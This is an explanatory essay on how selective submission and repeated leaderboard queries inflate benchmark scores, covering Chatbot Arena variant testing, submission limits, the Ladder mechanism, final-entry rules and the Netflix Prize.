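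One pair of scores is very weak evidence of how large such effects usually are. A 17-point gap between identical copies is compatible with any standard error above about 5 points. Taken at face value, the 38-point gap suggests that true scores in that family had a standard deviation of about 24 points, close to what the revised appendix implies. But another pair could easily have given 5 or 50. Singh and colleagues used only two copies in the first experiment because they did not want to take up more of the voters' time.

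### Is finding the best variant a benchmark's job?

The operators accept that private testing helps developers find models that voters prefer, and they see nothing wrong with it. *Feedback on Figure 7* describes helping to select the best model as "part of a benchmark's job". In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators said that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

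This is a good answer to the charge that real differences bias the ratings. If voters prefer one variant and the developer releases it, it deserves its high score and its users get the better model. But this answer depends on the assumption that Arena voters prefer what other users need.

A variant's true Arena score can be high because the model is generally better or because it has qualities that particularly appeal to Arena voters, such as a chatty style. Arena ratings don't separate the two, so choosing the top-rated variant favors both, in proportion to how much each varies between variants. In the earlier example, 28 of the 33 points came from a higher true Arena score. If general quality and appeal to Arena voters contributed equally and independently to the differences between variants, only about 14 of those 28 points would reflect general quality. If the chattier variants were also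 less accurate, the winner could be worse than the average variant for other purposes.

The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, shows how much a special appeal to voters can add to a rating. But a developer may also choose among variants that it has not tuned for the Arena.

The Aya-Vision-32B pair is closer to that ordinary case. The two versions scored about equally on Cohere's internal tests but 38 points apart on the Arena. The voters may have noticed a quality that the internal tests didn't detect, or one version may merely have suited the Arena's visitors. To find out which, a developer would have to show both versions to another group of users and see whether they had the same preference.

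Singh and colleagues argue that such choices are common. Near the end of development, a company often has several candidates that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks. A clear lead on the Arena can then settle the choice. The closer the candidates' scores on other tests, the more the decision depends on Arena voters' tastes and on luck.

### Human voters and machine judges

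*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) later estimated the luck by repeatedly drawing random samples from 4,676 published Arena battles and measuring how much each model's rating varied. Multiplying the standard deviation of a model's rating across these samples by e(K) gives the average gain from publishing the best of K equally good variants.

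The study compares human votes with the verdicts of language models, which many benchmarks use as judges because they are cheaper. A machine judge adds its own sources of variation, since different judges, or the same judge with differently worded instructions, may prefer different answers. For 27 variants, the gains in rating points were:

| Judging method | In the sample (median of 163 battles per model) | Projected to 3,464 votes per model |
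|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One machine judge with one set of instructions | 56 | 41 |
| Three machine judges, each with five sets of instructions | 32 | 7 |

The larger number of votes is the median for models entering the live leaderboard. The projection of 10 points for human voters is close to the 12 that the simple formula gives for that many votes. A developer who tests dozens of variants on the Arena and waits for about 3,000 votes on each can therefore gain roughly 10 to 15 points by luck, according to three independent calculations.

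According to Messing's figures, submitting the best of 27 variants raises a model's Arena rating by 10 points at the usual number of votes, or by 45 if the model has very few. Messing's discussion section gives 56 points, but in the table that figure is for a single machine judge and a small sample, whereas the Arena ranks models by human votes.

Collecting more data reduces the gain much less when a single machine judge decides the battles. More battles average out the luck of which questions came up, but the peculiarities of that judge and its instructions remain. Averaging over either judges or instructions reduces the gain in the sample from 56 points to 46, and averaging over both reduces it to 32.

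The projected 41 points apply best to tests that developers run themselves, because they can then try several judges and instructions and report the most favourable combination. Messing finds that the choice of judge accounts for the largest share of the variation a developer could exploit. If an organiser sets the same judge and instructions for everyone, developers can't choose them, but they can still tune their models to score well with that judge.

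A panel of machine judges reduces the reward for selecting by luck, but it may also be consistently wrong. In battles where human voters had picked a winner, the panel agreed with them 72.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single judge using the same rating scale.

### How many hidden variants could a lead survive?

All these calculations require the number of variants, which leaderboard readers seldom know. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, start from a published lead and ask how many hidden variants the developer would need to have tested for luck to plausibly explain it. They based this on the "file-drawer number" proposed by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal in 1979, the number of unpublished studies finding no effect needed to undermine a published finding.

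If two models are equally good, the first has only a 5% chance of leading the second by more than 1.64 standard errors, so a larger lead normally counts as evidence that the first is better. A single model has a 0.6% chance of leading an equally good rival by at least 2.5 standard errors. But if a developer tests 27 variants that are all as good as the rival, and their leads are independent, the chance that at least one leads by that much is 15%.

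When variants of one model answer a fixed set of questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, as those of similar models do on Kaggle. The developer therefore gets fewer independent chances of a lucky result. Yang and Chen represent this with ρ, the correlation between two variants' scores, which is 1 if chance always moves the scores together and 0 if it moves them independently.

Their formula extends the earlier calculation for independent scores to such variants. If all k variants are exactly as good as the rival, then

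P(best lead > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))^k]

Here m is the lead in units of one score's standard error, and G is the chance variation shared by all k leads. G includes the rival's luck, because every lead is measured against the same rival score. Once G is fixed, the leads vary independently, so the probability that all k stay below m is again the probability for one lead raised to the power k. Averaging this over the possible values of G gives the overall probability.

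For 27 hidden variants and a rival whose score has a correlation of 0.5 with theirs, a lead has to exceed the following values to count as evidence:

| Lowest correlation between variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent variants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| No assumption | 2.90 | 27 |

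The calculation uses the lowest correlation between any two variants, not the average. A family of many near-copies and one very different variant may have a high average correlation, but the different variant still gives the developer a separate chance of a lucky score.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of downloadable models by their average score on several fixed benchmarks. In the older version of that leaderboard, the top model led the runner-up by 2.61 standard errors, which would be convincing if its developer had tested only that model. The number of hidden variants the lead could survive depends heavily on how similar they were:

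| Lowest correlation between variants | Hidden variants the lead survives | After allowing for errors in the estimated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The lead would survive 27 variants under the stricter calculation only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.849. In 12 families of related models on the same leaderboard, the lowest correlation within each family ranged from 0.565 to 0.792. This suggests that the lead would not survive, but the models in a private family could be more alike than those in any of these 12. Other leads are easier to judge. The third-placed model's lead of 1.81 standard errors fails with as few as three hidden variants. A lead of 3.01 standard errors on the newer version of the leaderboard survives 27 variants under every correction in the main comparison.

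Even someone with access to all the variants could get very different estimates of their similarity, depending on how they measured it. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a mathematics test with 1,319. When they pooled all the questions, the typical correlation between two versions was about 0.9. But the leaderboard averages benchmark scores, and the correlation between the versions' average scores was only 0.46. A shorter test has a noisier score, so GSM8K caused 91% of the chance variation in the average, and the versions agreed much less on its questions.

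That figure comes from treating the questions within each test as a random sample of possible questions. When the researchers instead treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the random sample, the correlation between the same five versions rose to 0.92. An estimate of how many hidden variants a lead could survive therefore depends on whether the relevant luck is in the choice of questions or the choice of subjects.

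Yang and Chen examined all 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the older version of the leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead lacked statistical support even before any correction for selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. With 27 hidden variants and a correlation of at least 0.56, their method supported none of the other three leads. A simpler correction that assumes nothing about similarity still supported one of the three. Their own method did not apply to that pair because the two models were too similar.

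The ranking as a whole still means something, because many small gaps can add up to a large one. With 395 models, neighbours are bound to be close. If every gap were 0.17 standard errors, a model would need to be about ten places above another for its lead to be convincing. But a difference of one or two places is weak evidence that one model is better, whether or not anyone tested variants in private.

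Developers also submit many models in public. The leaderboard's records list 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations, an average of six each, and 3.2% of them submitted at least 27. These counts do not show how many candidates any particular entry was chosen from, since an organisation may submit unrelated models or test other candidates on its own computers.

On Chatbot Arena, similarity between variants does much less to limit the gain from luck. In 135,632 published battles, Yang and Chen found almost no correlation between the chance errors of models from the same developer. This is expected, because each model is judged by its own voters on its own questions. A developer that tests 27 variants on the Arena therefore gets nearly 27 independent chances at a lucky rating, even if the variants are almost the same.

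The experimental version of Llama 4 placed in the top ten of a reconstructed Arena ranking, but it led the next model by only one standard error, which would be unconvincing even if Meta had tested only one variant. The largest gap between adjacent models near the top was 3.9 standard errors, which would still be convincing if the higher-ranked model were the best of 27 variants.

The method does not estimate how many variants a developer tested, so a lead that fails the test is not evidence of secret testing. The method also assumes that the developer chose all the variants before seeing any scores, so it gives no upper limit on the gain from using early results to build later variants.

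## Do submission limits and coarser scores stop the leak?

Organisers can make it harder for competitors to build on earlier results by giving them fewer scores or less informative ones. The usual defence is to limit submissions. Researchers have also designed scoring rules that make each score reveal less, and at least one contest has used such a rule.

### What a limit buys

One way to measure a submission limit is by how many bits the scores can carry. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. A score between 0 and 1 printed to five decimals has 100,001 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂(100,001), or about 17 bits. Two submissions a day for 90 days produce 180 scores, which can carry about 3,000 bits. In principle, that is enough to reveal the yes-or-no labels of about 3,000 photographs.

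Real attacks get less information. On 4,000 labels, files of random answers nearly always score within two percentage points of 50%, so each accuracy score carries about 7 bits on average. Still, a submission limit reduces the leak only in proportion to the number of submissions, and never to zero. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) lists "indirect leakage through score reporting" among the problems that contest organisers have to plan for.

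Submission limits vary widely. *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation* describes a 2022 contest in which DREAM, a consortium that runs prediction contests in biology and medicine, allowed up to 20 submissions a week. A competitor's question in *Urgent* (2026) shows a limit of three in any seven days on the platform DrivenData. On Zindi, jonanakai (2026) asked in *Submission Limits* why the site allowed 5 submissions a day and 100 in total when the written rules allowed 10 and 300. Zindi replied that it had revised the limits the week before, while the contest was running.

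The table shows how much these and other limits would hinder a competitor who submits random answers and takes a majority vote of the files that happen to score well. Every contest is assumed to last 90 days and have 4,000 public yes-or-no labels.

| Contest | Limit | Most submissions in 90 days | Public score of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, cervical cancer (2017) | 5 a day | 450 | 57.5% |
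| DREAM, gene regulation (2022) | 20 a week | 260 | 55.7% |
| Kaggle, LANL earthquakes (2019) | 2 a day | 180 | 54.8% |
| Zindi, fish ponds (2026) | 5 a day, 100 in total | 100 | 53.6% |
| DrivenData (2026) | 3 in any 7 days | 39 | 52.2% |
| ImageNet (2015) | 2 a week | 26 | 51.8% |

Cutting the allowance from 450 submissions to 26 reduces the false gain by only about three quarters, because the gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Limits work better against a competitor who extracts labels a few at a time, since halving the allowance doubles the time needed. But a patient team can still wait, as the LANL team did by spending 44 days finding the public segments.

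Submission limits also hinder honest competitors. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), several of whom help run the DREAM contests, call limits and rounding "far from ideal" in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* because both also keep participants from refining their models. In *Increase submissions limit*, on DrivenData's forum, kirusha made the same complaint and added that the rules put late entrants at a disadvantage. The reply cited computing time, the size of the dataset and the risk of overfitting to the test set. Competitors can partly make up for a tight limit by testing on held-back training data, but that works poorly when training data are scarce or differ from the test data.

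### Thirty accounts at ImageNet

Limiting each competitor's submissions also requires the organisers to know who the competitors are. The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a contest to recognise objects in photographs, allowed two submissions a week to its test server. The organisers announced on 19 May 2015 that one group had evaded the limit by creating several accounts (ImageNet, 2015).

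A fuller notice from ImageNet (2015) on 2 June identified the group as a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of these submissions within five days in March, but the organisers did not notice the irregularities until 14 May.

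According to the notice, the extra scores could have let the team pick the best of many very similar models, for "a small but potentially significant advantage", and use the test data to decide which methods to develop further. The benefit from picking a lucky model was probably tiny. If a model gets 5% of the contest's 100,000 test images wrong, the standard error of its score is 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good, unrelated models would look about 0.19 points better than it was, compared with 0.15 points for the best of 48. Similar models would gain less. It is harder to estimate how much the scores helped the team choose its methods.

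The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked Baidu not to submit to the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. The team apologised for "this mistake" in a message signed by Ren Wu. According to MIT Technology Review's *Baidu’s Artificial-Intelligence Supercomputer Beats Google at Image Recognition* (2015), Baidu had used the results to claim that it had beaten other research teams, and on 1 June it amended its technical paper to admit the breach.

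Baidu then fired a team leader who, it said, had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. Its statement did not name the person, but the company had earlier identified Wu as the team's leader (Chen, *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*). Wu told AIwire (2015) that "we didn't break any rules" and that the allegation of cheating was baseless, which is hard to reconcile with the apology.

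*AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015) took a more lenient view. It found Wu's explanation plausible and suggested checking it against the server's full record of the team's submissions, because checking test results too often in order to learn about a model is different from deliberately exploiting the test. This difference matters more for judging the people involved than for judging the score.

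Platforms now explicitly ban extra accounts. DrivenData's *Code submission format* allows one account per participant, and Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines* sets immediate disqualification as the penalty for having more than one. When a new team forms, Zindi also subtracts the members' earlier submissions from the team's allowance. According to a summary by Aralia, an education company, Kaggle lets teams merge only if their combined submissions fit within the limit, and it doesn't raise the daily allowance for larger teams.

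Submission limits can be hard to enforce. In *How many submissions are allowed in both the categories*, saikiran.bonthu (2024) asked about the limit in a Grand Challenge contest and was told that each team could submit two models. The organisers could not prevent a team of n people from submitting 2n models, so they asked teams to coordinate.

Competitors can also get more scores within the rules by using submissions that others have published. The LANL probing team collected almost four times as many scores this way as it had from its own submissions.

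A shared test leaks to the whole field in the same way. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), a report by the organizers of a visual puzzle-solving contest, estimates that competitors had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. Each score revealed little, but only teams that published their code could win a prize, so later entrants could build on whatever had scored well.

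### Rounding and noise

Printing scores to three decimals instead of five reduces the information in each one, but still leaves about 10 of the original 17 bits. Rounding can spoil attacks on log-loss, but it does little against attacks that take a majority vote of random submissions.

A competitor can also exploit the points where a rounded score changes. Suppose 300 public photographs are scored to the nearest percentage point. A file with 211 correct answers scores 70.33%, shown as 70%, and one with 212 scores 70.67%, shown as 71%. A competitor who has found a file just below such a boundary can again test one answer at a time, because the displayed score rises whenever a change corrects an answer.

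Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks does not stop the leak either. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes an attack that uses two accounts. The competitor submits a file from one account and uses the other to submit a copy with one answer changed. If the second account ranks higher, the change was right. The competitor then repeats the process from the better file, letting the accounts overtake each other, and can eventually reach a perfect score without seeing any scores.

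Organisers can instead add a random number to each score. If the noise were as large as the standard error of accuracy on 4,000 labels, 0.79 percentage points, the majority vote of 400 random files would gain about 5 points instead of 7. But the noise would also blur the difference between two models an honest competitor was comparing by more than a point, which is larger than most late improvements in a contest. Noise of this size would therefore hinder honest work at least as much as it hinders the attack.

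Chaibub Neto and colleagues point out another weakness of noise that changes with each submission. A competitor can submit the same file many times and average the scores, and 100 repetitions reduce the noise to a tenth. The organisers can reject identical files, but then they also have to watch for nearly identical ones.

One DREAM contest added noise to its scores by changing which patients it tested on. According to *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis*, participants predicted how patients with a form of leukaemia would fare, and could submit once a week for 12 weeks. Each week the organisers scored the predictions on a different random selection of about 75 of the 100 test patients. For a model that predicts 75 of the 100 correctly, this shifts the measured accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points from week to week. The contest needed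 some such protection because the final evaluation used the same 100 patients.

### How the Ladder mechanism works

The Ladder mechanism, which Blum and Hardt proposed as an alternative to fixed submission limits, gives out a new score only when there is a clear improvement. It keeps a record of the score it last reported to each competitor and handles a new submission as follows:

1. It computes the submission's actual score on the public part.
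2. If that score beats the recorded one by more than a set margin, it rounds the new score to a multiple of the margin, then records and reports it.
3. Otherwise, it reports the old score again.

Here is a made-up run with a margin of one percentage point:

| Submission | Actual public score | Score it has to beat | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | none | 70% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 71% | 70% |
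| 3 | 69.1% | 71% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.4% | 71% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 72% | 71% |
| 6 | 72.6% | 72% | 73% |
| 7 | 73.8% | 74% | 73% |

The competitor can't tell that the second submission was better than the first or that the third was worse. Changing one answer in 300 moves the actual score by only a third of a point, which usually leaves the displayed score unchanged.

Zheng shows that a simpler rule serves the same purpose. The leaderboard displays each competitor's best score so far, rounded to the chosen precision. A weaker submission doesn't change the displayed score, and rounding hides small improvements.

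### Why few reported improvements mean little leakage

Blum and Hardt measure the Ladder's error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the reported score and the true accuracy of the competitor's best submission so far. For k submissions and n public labels, a suitable margin keeps this error, with high probability, to the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With ordinary scoring, the error can reach the order of

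√(k / n)

Both expressions leave out constant factors, so they show how the error grows but not how large it will be in a particular contest. With 4,000 labels, increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's expression by only about 11%.

The proof works by counting what a competitor could possibly learn. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by a margin of η at most about 1/η times, or 100 times for a margin of one point. To reconstruct everything the competitor has seen, it is enough to list which submissions produced a rise and what the new scores were. Every other report merely repeated the previous one. Blum and Hardt show that this list fits into

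B = (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η)

bits. With a one-point margin and 10,000 submissions, B is about 2,200. Ordinary scores with five decimals could carry about 166,000 bits.

There are therefore at most 2^B possible histories of feedback. If the competitor follows a fixed method for choosing each submission, each history determines the next submission, so someone could in principle list every possible submission before seeing any score. The competitor is in effect choosing from a fixed list of at most 2^B files, so the usual limit for the best of a fixed list applies. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that limit is about √(1/(ηn)).

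A wider margin makes the menu smaller but can hide more real progress, up to η. The best compromise sets the two errors, √(1/(ηn)) and η, equal. This gives η³ = 1/n, which explains the cube root in the guarantee.

The cube root also means that the guarantee requires many labels. Zheng calculates that a precision of 0.1 takes about 1,000 public labels and a precision of 0.01 about a million, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Few contests have a million labels to spare, and Zheng suggests that they might be more useful as training data. However, these figures assume the worst conceivable competitor, and no known attack comes close to causing as much error as the guarantee allows.

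### The simulated attack and the Kaggle replay

Choosing a margin in advance is difficult because improvements may be large early in a contest and tiny by the end. Blum and Hardt therefore built a version without a fixed margin. It compares each new submission with the best earlier one item by item and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. With 4,000 labels, the required improvement is about 0.3 percentage points if exactly one of the two submissions is right on 4% of the items, and about 1.1 points if the two are unrelated files of random answers.

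They tested this version on the simulated contest with 4,000 public labels, using random files and a majority vote. They adapted the attack to keep only the files that raised the reported score, because the others gave the attacker no information. The reported score stayed within the range expected of the luckiest single file, which is about 52.3% for 400 files. A majority vote under ordinary scoring would reach about 57%. The attack failed because each file had to beat the best score so far. Among 400 random files, only six or seven would do so even if no margin were required, and a vote among so few files adds little.

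Blum and Hardt also replayed a real contest, Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction, which had 200 teams, 3,600 public items and 8,400 final ones. They ran 1,785 submissions through the Ladder and recomputed both leaderboards. Among the top ten, two entries swapped places on the final leaderboard and three changed order on the public one. Chance could explain changes of this size. On the final data, they could reliably distinguish the public leader from only two of the next nine entries.

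The replay is good evidence that the Ladder does not disrupt an accurate ranking, but not that it would have improved this one, since there was hardly any overfitting to correct. The competitors had also worked with Kaggle's full scores. With the Ladder's sparser feedback, they might have submitted different models, perhaps worse ones, though the AI agents that Bertran and colleagues studied did no worse without full scores.

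### Attacks that get past the Ladder

Zheng breaks the version without a fixed margin by starting with a file that is half ones and half zeros, then swapping a one with a zero in each submission. If both answers were wrong, the swap raises the score by 2/n. This exceeds the standard error of the difference, which is only about 1.4/n because two items changed, so the Ladder reports the improvement. On 1,000 labels, a competitor could try 500 separate pairs. Both answers would be wrong in about a quarter of them, and correcting these would raise the public score from 50% to about 75%. A fixed margin of one point blocks this attack because one swap changes the score by at most 0.2 points.

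Small tests create a different problem, which Chaibub Neto and colleagues demonstrated with simulated data on 120 people and 1,000 measurements of each. They shuffled the values to be predicted so that no measurement was useful. The attacker submits a separate model for each measurement and notes the last one for which the Ladder reports an improvement. The next round combines that measurement with each of the others, and later rounds add measurements in the same way. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the average squared error on the public part had fallen to about 0.4, although a useless model should score about 1.

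Chaibub Neto and colleagues' remedy, LadderBoot, adds noise to the Ladder by reporting an average over several random resamples of the public items instead of the actual score. The attacker can then no longer easily see where the last improvement occurred. Averaging ten resamples hid the improvement well, but averaging 100 left too little noise. They still recommend a limit on submissions, because a competitor could average the noise away. Purely as an illustration, they suggest that an organiser who would otherwise allow 3 submissions might be able to allow 30 with the Ladder or 300 with LadderBoot.

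*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proved that noise can also improve the general guarantee. Its algorithm, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to the reported score. This reduces the order of the error from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million labels, these expressions equal 0.01 and 0.004. Hardt also proved that no rule can do better than 1/n^(1/3) if its reports stay close to the actual public scores, as the original Ladder's do. He chose the Shaky Ladder's settings for the proof and warns that they may not suit a real contest.

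None of these guarantees survives an unlimited supply of accounts. The Ladder keeps a separate record for each account, so a competitor with M accounts can collect M sets of improvements. Zheng proves that the error is then at most of the order of

(M × log k / n)^(1/3)

A competitor with 30 accounts, like Baidu's team, could therefore force the organisers to use 30 times as many labels for the same guarantee. If the competitor opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder has no earlier score to compare with and reports every score, as an ordinary leaderboard would. In Zheng's simulation with 1,000 labels, a competitor using 1,000 accounts and a majority vote reached a public score of about 80%.

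Blum and Hardt assumed one account per team, but they also suggested a stricter arrangement that doesn't need this assumption. It keeps one record for each rank on the leaderboard, and a new submission takes a rank only if it beats the recorded score there by the margin, so opening another account does not reset the score a team has to beat.

### The reusable holdout

The Ladder only has to track the best submission. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, including Hardt, published a more general method called the reusable holdout, meant to answer many questions about a hidden dataset. A researcher might ask how accurate several models are, or whether a symptom is more common among patients who recover.

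The method uses a training set that the researcher can see and a holdout set that only the software can access. For each question, the software computes the answer on both sets. If the two answers agree to within a threshold, it returns the training answer. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with some noise added. It also adds noise to the comparison. Suppose the threshold is 2 points. If a model scores 81.0% on the training set and 80.3% on the holdout set, the software returns 81.0%. If a model scores 84% and 80%, the software returns about 80%, which shows the researcher that the model has overfitted.

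In the first case, the researcher learns almost nothing about the holdout except that the two answers were close. In the second, the noise hides the influence of any single item, so changing one item would hardly alter the chances of any particular answer. Computer scientists call this property differential privacy. A researcher who cannot detect the influence of individual items has little to overfit to. Hardt's analysis of the Shaky Ladder relies on the same idea.

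The software has a fixed budget of noisy answers, and the guarantee ends when the budget runs out. Questions on which the two sets agree don't use any of the budget. That suits simple statistical questions, but many modern models score almost perfectly on their training data and much lower on new data. For these models, the gap between the two sets would exceed the threshold on nearly every question, and each time would use up some of the budget. A contest would also have to collect either the models or their predictions for the training set.

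Under a standard assumption about which problems computers cannot solve quickly, no practical method can stay accurate on many more than n² questions when each may depend on earlier answers. For up to n questions, the lowest error that Hardt reports for such general methods grows with the fourth root of the number of questions, so asking 16 times as many doubles the error. The Ladder avoids the n² limit because it is not designed to give an accurate score for every submission.

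### Who has adopted these rules

DREAM has used LadderBoot in a real contest to predict how strongly chemical compounds bind to kinases, a family of proteins that many cancer drugs target. *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors* reports that teams could make three submissions in the first round and two in the last. Between those rounds, the organisers held an extra round with one submission a day for 60 days and used a modified LadderBoot to prevent overfitting. The software resampled each team's new and previous submissions 10,000 times and updated the score only if the evidence favoured the new submission by more than three to one.

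LadderBoot let the organisers raise the submission limit from 3 to 60, but not remove it. DREAM described more conventional protection for the 2022 gene regulation contest. It scored weekly submissions on 13% of the test data, showed only overall scores and kept the rest of the data for the final evaluation.

Kaggle has apparently kept ordinary scoring. Packt's handbook tells competitors to expect a score soon after every submission, whereas the Ladder would often withhold it. The organisers' comments above explain why they limit submissions, but not why they haven't taken stronger measures.

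One likely reason is that the benefit would be small. Kaggle already decides prizes on a separate part of the test, and Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting even on the public part in most large contests. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats as an open question why benchmarks should give reliable rankings despite such heavy reuse. Blum and Hardt offer a partial explanation. Competitors who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one already follow the Ladder's rule, even if the platform doesn't enforce it.

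The Ladder would also make contests less pleasant, because a competitor whose score doesn't change can't tell whether the new model is slightly better, much worse or broken by a programming error. Small contests have the most to gain from protection, but they would also need the widest margin.

### Why selective submission remains

Rules that restrict what competitors can learn from their scores do not remove the advantage of selective submission, because it does not depend on using one score to improve the next.

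Adding noise to the scores would increase the advantage. If the Arena published scores with added noise as large as the standard error after 3,000 votes, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 18 points by luck instead of 13, because the scores would vary more by chance. Rounding to the nearest ten points would leave the average gain about the same.

The Ladder shows only each competitor's best result, so it would not tell readers how many variants had failed. Blum and Hardt also prove that no scoring rule can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if the competitor fixes all k submissions in advance. Any scoring rule therefore carries some risk of rewarding the luckiest submission. Critics of the Arena have proposed limiting the number of variants, which would at least reduce a developer's chances of a lucky result.

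## Do final-submission rules and fresh tests protect the ranking?

Organisers who can't stop competitors from learning from the public leaderboard can award prizes based on a different test. Kaggle does this with its final leaderboard and also restricts which submissions count there. According to Packt's handbook, competitors choose a few final entries, usually two, before the contest closes, and Kaggle reveals the final scores only afterwards. Zindi also lets users select two. PokeAgent, a contest for AI agents that play Pokémon, was stricter. Its *Official Competition Rules* (2025) allowed a team to submit five times a day for 16 weeks, or about 560 times, but to name only one final entry.

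### Why the number of final entries matters

Kaggle has a final score for every submission, so it could rank each team by its best one, but teams that submitted more would then have more chances at a lucky high score.

Suppose the final part has 8,400 items, as in the Photo Quality Prediction contest, and each of a team's entries would be right on 80% of new items. The standard error of one entry's final score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 8,400), or 0.44 percentage points. The higher score of two unrelated entries is too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors, or 0.25 points. With 500 unrelated entries, the highest score is too high by an average of about 3.04 standard errors, or 1.3 points.

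A team's entries are usually variations on one model, so their scores share much of the same random error. The last column of the table assumes that, for any two entries, one is right and the other wrong on 4% of the items.

| Entries that count | Average gain from luck, unrelated entries | Average gain from luck, similar entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 points | 0.09 points |
| 5 | 0.51 points | 0.18 points |
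| 100 | 1.09 points | 0.39 points |
| 500 | 1.33 points | 0.47 points |

Even half a point can decide a close contest, and luck matters more on smaller tests. With 600 final items, luck would add about 5 points to the best of 500 unrelated entries and about 0.9 to the best of two.

The rule works because the team chooses without seeing any final scores. It may well pick the entry that was luckiest on the public part, but if the split is random, that luck does not carry over to the final items. A second entry lets the team hedge, for example by choosing one model that did well on the public leaderboard and another that did well on its own held-back data.

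DrivenData instead considers all of a competitor's entries and automatically uses the one with the best final score. It explained this on its forum in reply to BorisV, and again to IgChar in *Can participants select which submissions will be considered at the end*. In BorisV's thread, other competitors called this a lottery in which each submission is a ticket. One said that changing only the random seed of their best model could move it down to fourth or fifth on the public leaderboard, so they had a reason to keep resubmitting it with new seeds.

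DrivenData replied that its submission limits prevent anyone from winning by volume alone. The limits do reduce the problem, since three submissions a week for 90 days give 39 entries, and the best of 39 similar entries on 8,400 items would gain about 0.33 points from luck. But a competitor in the thread also objected that the rule rewards unstable models. Suppose one team's entries average 80.2% and vary by only 0.1 points (one standard deviation), while another's average 79.8% and vary by 0.4. On average, the steadier team has the higher best score if two entries count (80.3% against 80.0%), but the unstable team does if 39 count (80.7% against 80.4%).

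The organisers of a contest on Hugging Face changed their rules for this reason. They had planned to reveal the final scores before the deadline and let each participant choose a best entry, but they explained in *ANNOUNCEMENT* that this would favour people "with many diverse entries". They kept the final scores hidden and let participants name up to five entries instead of one. This leaves a little more room for luck than Kaggle's limit of two, but far less than the original plan.

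The final score should also leave out the public items. In a contest on the platform AIcrowd, the final ranking used all 1,473 test items, including the 60% that had produced the public scores. Competitors in *Submission rules* complained that this encouraged them to tune their models to the public leaderboard and to submit as many varied models as possible. A competitor who gained 10 points on the public items by extracting labels would have kept 6 of them in the final score.

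### What the rule cannot stop

A limit of two final entries reduces the role of luck only if each competitor has one account. With 30 accounts, the number Baidu's team used at ImageNet, a competitor could name 60 final entries. In the example with 8,400 items, the best of 60 unrelated entries would gain about 1 point by luck.

The rule also does not help when the public and final parts share a peculiarity that new data would lack. Suppose all the X-rays in a contest come from one hospital, which scans its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. A model that relies on the mark will do well on both parts but badly at other hospitals. The team may have chosen that model because of its public scores, and the final scores will not reveal the mistake. In the LANL contest, the two parts even came from the same recording, so information about one could help a competitor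 predict the other.

### The Netflix Prize's quiz and test sets

Contests were showing entrants one score and choosing winners by another before Kaggle existed. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Netflix (2006) released more than 100 million ratings for training and withheld another 2.8 million. It divided the withheld ratings at random into a "quiz" set and a "test" set without disclosing which ratings were in which. Netflix published each submission's score on the quiz set on its website but based the prize only on test-set scores.

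Teams were scored by root mean squared error, where lower is better, and needed 0.8572 or less on the test set. Once a quiz score passed that mark, all teams had 30 days to submit further entries.

Two teams finished almost level in July 2009:

| | Quiz set | Test set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinematch, at the start | 0.9514 | 0.9525 | 0.0011 |
| BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 0.8554 | 0.8567 | 0.0013 |
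| The Ensemble | 0.8553 | 0.8567 | 0.0014 |

In the Netflix Prize, The Ensemble led on the quiz set but tied BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos on the test set to four decimal places. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

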